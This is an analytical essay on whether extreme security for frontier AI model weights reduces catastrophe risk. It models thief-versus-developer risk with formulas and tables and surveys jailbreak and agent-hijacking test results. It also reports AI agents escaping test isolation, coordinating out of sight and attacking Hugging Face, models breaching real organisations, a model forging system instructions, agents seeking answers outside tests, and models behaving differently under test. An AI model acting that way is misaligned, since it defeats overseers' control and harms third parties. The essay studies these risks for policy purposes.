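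The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those models had results published at or before launch. The review covered only disclosure, and SemiAnalysis acknowledged that the companies could have run tests privately. It gave no comparable figure for American companies, which have published safety reports for some of their major models.

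CAISI tests how models behave, so it doesn't have to rely on what companies disclose. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), the DeepSeek models complied with 95 to 100% of harmful requests and the American models with 5 to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models far more susceptible to agent hijacking, in which hidden text in an email or document takes over an AI agent, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI.

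The July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 were much more mixed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, but attacks that an automated system kept refining succeeded sooner than they did against the American models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused during ten tasks that involved building software attacks step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai and DeepSeek are different companies, and the two sets of tests weren't identical, so comparing the results doesn't measure national progress. The results still suggest that any single figure for the Chinese–American difference goes out of date quickly.

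CAISI's comparisons are also uneven. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the American models' safeguards as the public gets them, including any separate filters the developers had added. Z.ai's own service might have done better. CAISI also has a stake in the outcome because its tasks include advancing American leadership in AI, although its report on GLM-5.2 includes several results favorable to the Chinese model.

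CAISI's results get useful support from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation with no obvious reason to favour American companies. Concordia monitors models from 15 leading developers around the world. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 in tests of their safeguards, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. A fifth of all models scored below 60. Concordia treats dishonesty as a warning sign for loss of control, and on a benchmark of honesty only four models scored above 80, while 30% scored below 50. Its report for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to the post archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

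These refusal tests have limited bearing on r_T. They measure how well a developer protects the public from its own customers. A thief would remove the refusals from a stolen Claude or GPT whether or not its own models refuse harmful requests, and the tests don't measure how carefully it would then proceed.

### From companies to a ministry

If China stole an American model in a top-priority operation, an intelligence agency or the armed forces might keep it rather than pass it to DeepSeek or Z.ai, and no index grades those bodies. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern AI applications and their effects on users. A ministry that runs a model in secret has no public users, so the rules behind the Chinese companies' better marks might barely restrain it.

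Officials' public statements give some hints. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China narrows AI gap as US debates risks*, describe an article on the dangers of AI that Chen Yixin, the head of China's state security ministry, published in September 2026. He warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system, and named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws. He was mostly concerned with what enemies might do with AI, but a ministry that sees Claude as a hacking tool has an obvious use for a stolen copy. It may also have had practice, since an allegedly state-sponsored Chinese group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in cyberattacks in late 2025, as Yoshua Bengio recalled in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). However, even serious espionage and hacking count towards r_T only if they lead to mass harm.

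Other parts of the Chinese state do discuss losing control of AI. In September, Concordia reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged the danger. Later that month Zeng Yi, a Beijing safety researcher who sat on the Future of Life Institute panel that graded the companies, argued in a newspaper for Communist Party officials that nobody should deploy superintelligent AI until scientists have confirmed that people can control it. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville thinks many of Zeng's ideas will be new to his readers and may conflict with the industry's commercial aims.

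A government's concern about AI safety is more useful if it has technical staff to act on it. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, launched in 2025, was a network of existing organisations, and the network's main job was to represent the country abroad. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it didn't appear set up to test frontier models itself. That may have changed, and a ministry could also borrow engineers from AI companies.

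A secretive agency could plausibly be more careful than a Chinese company or less so. It might be more careful because it has no customers, is used to isolated networks, and answers to political leaders who dislike losing control, but it also has few outside critics and may want the model for offensive work. The company grades are weak evidence for a positive gap between Chinese holders and the best American developers. They are much weaker evidence about the thief that SL5 is supposed to keep out, and they provide no evidence about Russia, since the index includes no Russian developer.

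### Allied states

Allies spy on each other too, and an ally's intelligence service might want a model that an American company refuses to share. There is little reason to expect an ally to use the model for mass harm, but carelessness is harder to rule out. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, even though the institute regards the European Union as a leader in AI safety regulation. The reviewers noted that Mistral's leadership plays down frontier risks and sometimes dismisses them.

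A British agency that drew on UK AISI's staff might handle a stolen model as safely as its developer, or more safely if the developer is careless. UK AISI's staff test the most capable American models, and for their work on Kimi K3, the British and American institutes ran those models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. This access also shows that a trusted ally can get much of what it wants by asking. For allies, the main safety reasons to prevent theft are the added-holder case and the risk that an ally with weaker security would lose the weights to somebody else.

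### The developer's own record

A comparison also needs an estimate of r_D, which the incidents of 2026 make hard to treat as negligible. In July, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of a large number of its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The research group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation would score them. Colville explains that they first got out through an internal software tool with internet access.

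Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, one of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The Indian Express reports that Australia's government later said an OpenAI agent had broken into an official health portal.

None of this led to a catastrophe, but agents at the two companies with the best safety grades did escape from places where their developers meant to keep them. r_D doesn't depend on whether the agents acted of their own volition, though Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* may be right that there is little evidence the agents at Hugging Face did.

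Some people close to the industry fear much worse. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or in which the government is overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and calls such a short timescale an outlier. The day before Anthropic's stock market launch in November, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the severe risks of the company's work. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. These are opinions and can't be converted into a percentage. Reviewers also found that four of the same leading American companies had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies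 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The gap depends considerably on r_D, the developer's probability of catastrophe. If a thief's probability is 12%, the gap is 11 percentage points when r_D is 1% and four points when it is 8%.

Colville shows why it would be a mistake to compare countries by counting incidents. No Chinese developer has disclosed anything like the attack on Hugging Face, but China requires companies to report serious incidents only to the authorities, not to the public. American federal law doesn't generally require public disclosure either, but the victim can speak out, and Hugging Face did so before OpenAI published its own account. That route is also less reliable in China. According to the notes to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology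 policy, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but would probably keep the details of a major incident to itself.

The incidents that Chinese developers do admit resemble those seen elsewhere. Colville's review of their technical papers found that Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek had all seen agents use available network access to look for answers outside a test. DeepSeek's model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. None of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment, but the Chinese models were also weaker at hacking. r_T concerns the same model under different control, so a clean record with Kimi K3 is little evidence of how its makers would manage Mythos.

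### The gap that theft itself creates

Even if the thief is exactly as careful and well-meaning as the developer, r_T may be higher, because the weights come without the developer's monitoring, filters and records of the model's known faults.

CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 gives some idea of what an outsider can learn from a model's weights. CAISI published its results 22 days after the model's release and checked its set-up by reproducing some of Z.ai's announced scores. But Z.ai had also published recommended settings and a prompt for mathematics, without which the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower. Someone who stole an unreleased model might have neither instructions nor published scores to compare with, and could easily underestimate what it can do, which would be dangerous when deciding how securely to contain it.

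A cautious thief could close some of the gap by testing the model for longer before using it, since unlike a company it has no launch date to meet or investors to satisfy. It can also read the safety and incident reports that American companies publish. The developer's head start in knowledge may be smaller than it appears. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report.

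Longer testing has limits, however. The International AI Safety Report warns that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. Developers have the same problem, but they can at least compare the finished model with earlier versions. Longer testing would also delay a country that stole the model to catch up.

A thief who wants to hide the theft also can't easily invite outsiders to check its work. Anthropic, by contrast, let four METR researchers spend 11 weeks at the company in 2026 and has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Such access gives Anthropic a limited advantage, since the company decides who gets in and blacked out the most important evidence in METR's report, as Mother Jones notes.

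Secrecy can also make a stolen model safer in one respect, because fewer people use it. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and a developer's r_D includes the chance that one of its customers finds a way to do something terrible. A ministry that lets only a few hundred vetted staff use the model largely avoids that risk.

The gap could therefore be small or even negative for a patient agency that wants the model for a narrow purpose. It is probably largest for a country that steals an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research, because that thief would have the least documentation, the most reason to hurry and the most ambitious plans for the model.

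## How the benefit of preventing theft changes with the gap

Nobody can measure r_T or r_D, so we can't calculate how much a given theft would raise the risk of catastrophe. Example calculations can still show how that increase changes when the safety gap widens, closes or reverses. All the probabilities of catastrophe and theft used here are illustrations, not estimates.

If a developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over two years, r_D is 5%. The safety gap, r_T − r_D, is then 15 percentage points for a reckless thief with an r_T of 20%, zero for an equally careful thief with an r_T of 5%, and minus three points for a more careful thief with an r_T of 2%.

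### Two holders instead of one

In the added-holder case, the developer keeps its copy and the thief runs another. Suppose their failures are independent, meaning that a catastrophe at one makes a catastrophe at the other neither more nor less likely. The world then escapes only if both holders avoid a catastrophe, which has a probability of (1 − r_D)(1 − r_T). Without the theft, that probability is 1 − r_D. The theft therefore raises the probability of catastrophe by:

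r_T(1 − r_D)

The thief's risk is multiplied by 1 − r_D because the theft makes no difference if the developer causes a catastrophe anyway. The reckless thief adds 0.20 × 0.95, or 19 percentage points, which raises the total risk from 5% to 24%. The equally careful thief adds 4.75 points and the more careful thief adds 1.9.

The benefit of preventing theft shrinks as the thief gets safer, but it stays positive even when the thief is safer than the developer. The formula doesn't include the gap itself. Suppose the developer cuts r_D from 5% to 1% while the thief stays at 5%. The gap grows from zero to four points, but the risk that the theft adds only rises from 4.75 points to 4.95.

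In the added-holder case, a developer has to be extremely dangerous before its own faults make theft unimportant. If r_D were 50%, the reckless thief would still add ten points. So even if OpenAI and Anthropic have lost control of their agents too, it doesn't follow that it hardly matters who else has the model.

### One flaw in both copies

The independence assumption is harder to defend when the developer and the thief run the same weights. Training might have left the model with a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to seize control of computers once it judges that nobody can stop it. If the flaw causes a catastrophe at the developer, it may well cause one at the thief too, so the second copy adds less risk than the formula gives.

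In general, the theft raises the total risk by r_T minus the probability that both holders cause a catastrophe. In the extreme case where the safer holder causes a catastrophe only when the more dangerous one does, the total risk is the larger of r_T and r_D. The theft then adds r_T − r_D if the thief is more dangerous than the developer, and nothing otherwise. The increase is 15 points for the reckless thief and zero for the other two.

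Here the conclusion does depend on the gap. A thief who is at least as careful as the developer adds no risk. But even if the thief is more careful, the theft isn't beneficial, because the developer keeps its copy and still runs the same 5% risk.

How strongly the developer's and the thief's failures are correlated depends on the kind of catastrophe. Misuse failures are nearly independent. If a terrorist group steals a model to build a biological weapon, its success has little to do with whether one of the developer's customers misuses the model. Failures from loss of control through a flaw in the weights are closer to perfectly correlated, because both copies start with the same flaw. The correlation is weaker if the thief retrains the model, which, as Karnofsky pointed out, may damage the developer's alignment work. The developer may also find the flaw and fix its own copy while the thief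 keeps using the old one.

Most real situations probably lie between these extremes. If each extreme has a 50% chance of being right, an equally careful thief adds about 2.4 points. The claim that thieves are less safe than developers therefore matters much more to someone who mainly fears a flaw in the model than to someone who mainly fears misuse, whose case largely holds without it.

### When the outcome depends on who leads

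In the who-leads case, only the actor that ends up ahead can cause the catastrophe. Let p be the probability that the thief ends up ahead without stealing anything. The risk without theft is then p × r_T + (1 − p) × r_D. If theft raises the thief's chance of leading by s, p becomes p + s, and the risk changes by:

s(r_T − r_D)

The starting probability p cancels out, so how far behind the thief was matters only because it affects how large s can be. With s at 0.3, theft raises the risk by 4.5 points if the thief is reckless, doesn't change it if the thief is as careful as the developer, and lowers it by 0.9 points if the thief is more careful.

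| Thief | r_T | Added holder, independent failures | Added holder, same circumstances | Who leads, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 20% | +19 | +15 | +4.5 |
| Equally careful | 5% | +4.75 | 0 | 0 |
| More careful | 2% | +1.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

*Change in the probability of catastrophe after a theft, in percentage points, with r_D at 5%.*

Theft can reduce the risk only in the who-leads case. This case also gives the smallest increase for a reckless thief, because someone leads either way, so the thief's risk replaces the developer's instead of adding to it. Even if the theft were certain to put the thief in the lead (s = 1), it would add only 15 points.

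In the formula, the thief is equally dangerous whether it leads with a stolen model or with its own. This probably makes theft look slightly better than it is, since a country would know more about the faults of a model it built than of one it stole.

### Which case fits which future

The who-leads case fits the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner describes. Whoever is ahead when it starts may gain such a large advantage that nobody else's models matter much. The leader might disable its rivals' systems or outgrow them. The outcome would then depend on how carefully the leader handles the transition.

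The added-holder case fits a future in which capabilities keep spreading and several actors have comparable models. It assumes that one successful attack or escape is enough, and that no other holder can prevent it. This is most plausible for biological weapons, where a release in one city can become a pandemic. It is less obvious for cyberattacks, because a model that finds a flaw can also help the software's owner fix it.

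The industry in late 2026 looks more like the added-holder case. Several companies have models near the frontier, and anyone can download models only months behind it. But a long period of spreading capabilities could still end in a decisive race, so both cases may deserve some weight.

With independent failures, a theft by the more careful thief removes 0.9 points of risk in the who-leads case and adds 1.9 in the other. It therefore reduces the overall risk only if the who-leads case has a probability above about 68%. If theft were certain to put the thief ahead, it would remove three points in the who-leads case, and the threshold would fall to about 39%.

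So even if thieves were safer than developers, that would be a poor reason to neglect security unless we also had a strong view about how AI development will end. If the two were equally safe, preventing theft would have no safety benefit where the outcome depends on who leads or where a flaw in the weights is the only danger, but it would keep its 4.75-point benefit in the independent case.

### How much theft extreme security prevents

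The figures so far assume that a theft happens. The benefit of extreme security (SL5) is smaller, because SL4 would stop some thefts and SL5 would still let some through. Let d be the fall in the probability of theft from moving from SL4 to SL5. If a developer faces a 30% chance of theft over the two years at SL4 and a 10% chance at SL5, d is 0.2. Multiplying by d gives a benefit of 3.8 points instead of 19 if the thief is reckless, 0.95 instead of 4.75 if the thief is as careful as the developer, and 0.38 instead of 1.9 if the thief is more careful.

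We can't estimate d well from past cases, because no thefts of closed frontier weights have been publicly confirmed. Estimates therefore rest on expert opinion about attackers and defences, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the level that matters here.

The value of d also differs between thieves. SL4 should already stop nearly all terrorist groups, so moving to SL5 might lower their chance of theft by only half a percentage point. With an r_T of 20%, that reduces risk by about 0.1 points. The same move might lower a great power's chance of theft by 20 percentage points, which reduces risk by 0.95 points even if the great power is exactly as careful as the developer. The thieves with the widest safety gap can therefore add very little to the case for SL5.

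A thief may also be able to steal a comparable model from another developer. Suppose three developers have equally good models, and each faces an independent 30% chance of theft. The thief then has about a 66% chance of getting at least one model. If one developer moves to SL5 and cuts its chance of theft to 10%, the thief's chance falls only to 56%. If all three do so, it falls to 27%. A company's own d therefore overstates the value of its security, which rises when its competitors are secure too.

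### What the thief could have without stealing

A thief who is stopped from stealing a model might still get a comparable one later by training one, distilling one from a developer's public service, or downloading one that somebody has published. If so, the theft would only have given the thief the capability earlier, and the benefit of preventing it is only the avoided risk from that earlier access.

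To put a value on those months, we need an assumption about when catastrophes happen. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of frontier AI, uses a standard model from insurance in which harmful events arrive at a constant average rate. The paper itself calls the model simplistic, but it is a reasonable place to start. Suppose that the thief would get an equivalent model after L months, and that every month with such a model carries the same risk. Over 24 months, an early theft with independent failures then raises the probability of catastrophe by:

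(1 − r_D) × [(1 − r_T)^((24 − L)/24) − (1 − r_T)]

The expression in square brackets compares the thief's chance of avoiding a catastrophe if it starts L months late with its chance if it starts at once. If the thief has no alternative within the two years, L is 24 and the formula becomes r_T(1 − r_D) again. If it has to wait four months, the benefit of preventing theft falls from 19 points to 2.9 for the reckless thief and from 4.75 to 0.77 for the equally careful thief.

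| Months until the thief has an equivalent | r_T = 20% | r_T = 5% | r_T = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 or more | 3.80 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

*Risk avoided by extreme security, in percentage points, with r_D at 5%, d at 0.2 and independent failures.*

Stopping a reckless thief who could download an equivalent model in four months avoids 0.58 points of risk, while stopping a thief who is as careful as the developer but has no alternative avoids 0.95. So the thief's alternatives can matter more than its carelessness, but they get far less attention in the arguments for extreme security.

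The same formula applies to security that only delays a theft. If SL5 delayed the thief by four months and then failed, it would prevent the same four months of access.

### How far open models trail the frontier

Open-weight models give the best available indication of L. The International AI Safety Report says stolen closed weights would pose risks similar to those of open weights, except that the thief would have a more capable model, possibly without any of the mitigations that come with an open one.

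Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model so far and measured the time since the best model available was last not significantly better, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The lag was six months under a stricter rule that required the open model to score higher than the closed one. An earlier Epoch estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

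UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) looked only at cyber skills. It found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

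GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, has not clearly narrowed the gap. In October, Barry used Epoch's index of cyber skills to place it six to seven months behind the closed frontier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the model can build complete software attacks on its own. About five months earlier, their employer, Anthropic, had announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could. They present GLM-5.3 as an example of the similarly capable models that Anthropic had expected to follow. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in drawing attention to the dangers of its models.

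The newest figures, from 3 December, are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used a different index of general ability and measured the lag in days. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched the score of a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka also found that several of the most important open models released since 2024 started out roughly two to six months behind.

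The lag could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the possible gap for Chinese models at nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have improved their defences against distillation. If these measures work, they make stolen weights more valuable. With the numbers in the table, stopping the reckless thief is worth more than twice as much at nine months as at four.

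These estimates suggest that L is between two and nine months, but there are several reasons to think a thief would gain more time than that. The estimates measure how old closed models were when open ones caught up with them. A thief deciding whether to steal today's best model needs to know how long open models will take to catch up with it, and that may be longer. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

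Open models may also be weaker substitutes for closed models than they look. Epoch notes that they tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public tests. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than the best American models at building software attacks. If so, a thief who trains a model on another model's answers gets a noticeably worse model than they would by stealing the weights.

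Also, the estimates compare open models with closed models that have a public score. Epoch and Raschka both point out that companies may have better models they haven't released. If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, and open models catch up four months after the release, a thief who steals it the day it is finished has it seven months before open models catch up.

### What early access is worth to different thieves

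A terrorist group that can't train its own models has to wait for somebody to publish one, so the relevant gap is how far open models lag behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an overview of its research, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. A group without access to large servers might have to wait that long for a model it can run, but it would also struggle to run a stolen frontier model.

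Some attacks don't require the best model. The same overview lists an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. L is zero for a criminal who only wants to do this, because a free model is already good enough and stealing a better one would gain them nothing.

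China's own companies make most of the leading open models, so its alternative to theft is at least as good as the best model they have published, and better if they have a stronger unpublished one. In the added-holder case, this makes theft of a released model by China less dangerous than the same theft by a country with the same r_T but no AI industry.

The who-leads case may reverse that judgement. A country far behind is unlikely to lead even with a stolen model, but one a few months behind might. Here L affects the result through s. If both countries expect to compete for another ten years, a four-month gain hardly changes who wins, so s is close to zero. If AI is about to take over AI research, the same four months could decide who wins.

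Early access to a model helps a thief much more if the model can help improve its successors. Banerjee gives the hypothetical example of an unreleased model that makes research five times faster. In four months, a thief with enough chips to use it fully could do 20 months of ordinary research.

They may also matter more when defenders use the same months to prepare. AISI describes the lag of open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others have similar abilities without the safeguards. For example, according to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A thief who had taken the weights in April could have looked for the same flaws before anyone fixed them.

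The constant-rate formula does not account for the repairs defenders make during the lag. Suppose a thief has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it gets the model immediately, but only a 10% chance if it starts four months later, after defenders have repaired the worst weaknesses. If failures are independent, early access adds 9.5 percentage points of risk instead of 2.9. A short lag therefore reduces the value of security less when defenders can fix the danger quickly than when a few months of preparation may achieve little, as with biological weapons.

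### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas' largest omission may be what happens to the weights after the theft. They count only one thief, who could sell the weights or lose them to someone else. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, notes that the weights of the top open models take up only about one terabyte, and that nobody has yet found a way to verify that someone has deleted a copy. If a careful ministry with an r_T of 2% has a 10% chance of leaking the weights to a group with an r_T of 20%, the total risk rises from 2% to almost 4%. So r_T should include the risk from later holders, and a thief who uses the weights more safely than the developer may be no safer overall once the risk of leaks is included.

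The calculation also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. A thief with few chips might cause a smaller one than the developer could, and two holders who fail at the same time might do more damage than one. The calculation leaves out any good a second holder might do. A careful thief might discover a flaw the developer had missed, or use the model to defend its own networks, though it probably couldn't publish what it learned without admitting the theft.

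Finally, r_D stays fixed throughout, but a theft might make the developer hurry, and the security measures might slow it down. Either could change the risk by more than many of the figures in the table. With d at 0.2 and a four-month lag, stopping an equally careful thief avoids only 0.15 percentage points of risk, so a security programme that raised r_D from 5% to 5.2% would add more risk than it removed.

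## Whether secure weights buy time for safety or encourage racing

A developer in a hurry takes more risks, so r_D depends partly on how close its rivals are. Securing the weights keeps rivals further behind, which should let the leader slow down once its models become dangerous. But it also makes leading more valuable, which gives every developer a reason to hurry. Both effects would remain even if thieves were as safe as developers.

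### Spending a lead on safety

The lead-time argument assumes that AI development will reach a stage where mistakes could be catastrophic, probably when models can do most AI research themselves. As Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness, a developer that is well ahead by then can slow down, but only if its rivals can't copy its model.

A hypothetical example from an online discussion shows how much time could be at stake. Country X has a model that automates 90% of AI research and, at full speed, could use it to reach superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) in eight months. Country Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so it would need about 40 months with a stolen copy. But X knows so little about Y's progress that it can count on only five months. Without the theft, Y would first need at least 12 more months to build an equivalent model, so X could count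 on 17 months.

With only five months, X has no time to slow down, because it needs eight months even at full speed. With 17, it could spend half its computing power on safety and still finish in 16 months, if progress is proportional to computing power. It would also have an extra year to negotiate with Y.

The thief's r_T does not affect this calculation. X will have five months instead of 17 even if Y is as careful as X, or more so. A smaller safety gap could, however, weaken X's motive for hurrying. If X is rushing partly because it thinks Y would be reckless, it might worry less about finishing second to a careful rival, though it would probably still fear being dominated by one.

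The example also shows the argument's limits. Y's most likely time after the theft is 40 months, five times what X needs, so X hurries mainly because it is uncertain about Y. Good intelligence about Y's chips and research might let X slow down even after a theft. The example also assumes a large lead for security to protect. Estimates of how far open models trail the frontier range from about two to nine months. If Y needed only four months to build its own equivalent, X could count on nine months without the theft, barely more than it needs at full speed.

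Most importantly, the developer has to use its lead to work on safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. A secure lead should reduce that fear. But the paper also predicts that the chance of a lasting advantage will tempt states to take bigger risks, and it could tempt a leader as much as anyone. The leading American companies have already weakened some of their promises to pause.

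A company may also have less time to spare than its country does. If OpenAI is a year ahead of every Chinese developer but only a month ahead of Anthropic, it can't slow down much without losing its lead to Anthropic, even if it keeps Chinese spies out. A government could remove this problem by merging the companies, though centralising development might encourage racing in other ways.

### Why easy theft might discourage racing

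The opposite argument is that secure weights give countries more reason to race, because they make winning more valuable and losing more harmful. If the loser can soon steal the winner's model, the winner's advantage doesn't last and losing isn't a disaster. People who make this argument tend to present it as a plausible side effect of security rather than a reason to leave weights unprotected.

Suppose a country values being the only one with the most powerful AI at W, and being without it while its rival has it at L. If theft is impossible, the country has W − L at stake in the race. Now suppose the loser has a probability q of stealing the model soon afterwards, and that once both have it, they are equally well off. The stake falls to:

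(1 − q)(W − L)

If q is 90%, a tenth of the original stake is left. If extreme security cuts q to 10%, nine-tenths is left, which makes winning nine times as valuable. This exaggerates the effect because it assumes that the thief would end up as well off as the winner. Whichever of them had more chips could run more copies of the model and improve it faster, so there would be something to race for even if every theft succeeded.

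Peter Jordan, a software engineer, tests the argument on two extremes. In a world with no security, anyone could take any model, so training one would bring no profit or military advantage. AGI would arrive only if a rich group thought it would be good for everyone and paid for it as philanthropy. In a world with perfect security, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the others, so the incentive to race would be enormous. The real world is in between, so Jordan infers that each step towards better security makes racing more attractive.

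Jordan also noticed that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the stated aim of building AGI, even though states could very probably steal from the leading laboratories. By this argument, that risk should have made investors reluctant to pay for AGI, and he didn't have an explanation for why they paid anyway.

One likely reason companies keep racing despite the threat of theft is that spies don't take their customers, so investors can expect to make money even from a model that several governments have copied. The threat should deter governments more, because they care about having something their rivals lack, but companies currently do most of the racing.

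The two extremes, no security and perfect security, are also a poor guide to the levels between them. With no security, terrorists could take the models too, and Jordan accepts that the case for security is much stronger for people who mainly worry about misuse. A country that was far behind might respond to perfect security by giving up instead of racing harder.

The safety gap isn't part of this argument either, but it affects how much weight the argument deserves. Suppose that without security, the developer's chance of causing a catastrophe (r_D) and the thief's (r_T) are each 5%, and that their failures are independent. The total risk is then 9.75%. Security that kept the thief out but made the developer hurry would increase the total only if it pushed r_D above 9.75%. That threshold would be 24% with a reckless thief (r_T of 20%) and 6.9% with a careful one (r_T of 2%).

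The safer the thief is, the less extra racing it takes for security to backfire. If only the leader can cause a catastrophe and the thief is as safe as the developer, theft doesn't change the risk, so security that causes any extra hurry does more harm than good. These figures include only the developer's hurry. A rival that couldn't steal might also rush its own project, which would make security look worse.

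### When extreme security arrives

habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, suspects that easy theft would calm a race in two ways. A country has less reason to sprint if its opponents can catch up almost at once. And countries that can steal each other's models know how good those models are, which he thinks matters more.

In his example, two countries are equally matched, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. Both invest more to be safe, each sees the other doing so, and both invest more again. He thinks knowing how many nuclear weapons an opponent has helps to prevent this kind of spiral. He guesses that the best arrangement would give the major nations access to competing models, though he says he isn't confident about how security affects racing.

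Other people in the discussion pointed out problems with the nuclear comparison. A country that steals a rival's model to inspect it then has the model, whereas counting a rival's missiles doesn't give it any missiles. Missiles barely help a country build more missiles, while a capable model can speed up research on the next one. Beyond a few thousand warheads, extra ones make little difference, but a country that steals a model and declines to improve it may fall far behind one that does improve it. habryka replied that computing power will probably matter more than the weights, in which case the thief would still be some way behind.

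Countries might be able to check on each other without stealing each other's models. One suggestion was for developers to give rivals limited access to their models over the internet. The objection was that rivals couldn't easily tell whether they were using the developer's best model or a deliberately weakened one. Ordinary spying would probably work better, because spies can learn a model's test results without copying the model. A developer could then protect its weights quite well while its rivals still had a fair idea of its progress.

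The more serious objection to habryka's view is that the choice is between having extreme security early and having it late. Suppose a company with weak security builds a model, mainly for commercial reasons, that makes AI research ten times faster. China steals it immediately. The American government then secures the company, so China can't take the next models. But China's research is now much faster too, and the United States has to race towards AI far smarter than people to stay ahead. If extreme security had been in place earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a stronger position in negotiations.

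I think easy theft can discourage a race only if countries expect it to stay easy. If they expect the weights to be secured later, they have a strong reason to steal them now and then compete for a lead that rivals can no longer steal. Late security would therefore combine the harms of theft with the harms of racing for a valuable prize.

Extreme security seems likely to arrive late, and even the SL5 Task Force expects this on the present course. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that a company that didn't take security seriously from the start has to change its whole culture, including its staff's habit of gossiping about confidential work.

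habryka doubts that security able to stop states will arrive at all, because attackers have such a large advantage against any system that is connected to the internet or that thousands of people can use. If he is right, the choice is between slower theft and faster theft, and the extreme-security prize never appears.

A developer that hasn't prepared might also have to stop work while it installs better protection, and people who want a pause might welcome that. But a developer in a close race may well keep working without the protection. The pause would also come too early, since it would be better to stop once the developer has models powerful enough to help with safety research.

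A smaller safety gap between thieves and developers doesn't affect the argument about timing, because an early theft shrinks the lead whoever the thief is. It does strengthen the case for habryka's preferred arrangement, in which the major powers all have competing models, but only if the gap is small because everyone is careful. Two equally reckless powers would have no gap between them, but it would still be dangerous to trust them with the same model. The arrangement also does nothing about terrorists. Another participant argued that a group seeking a biological weapon may need only a little use of a model to get instructions.

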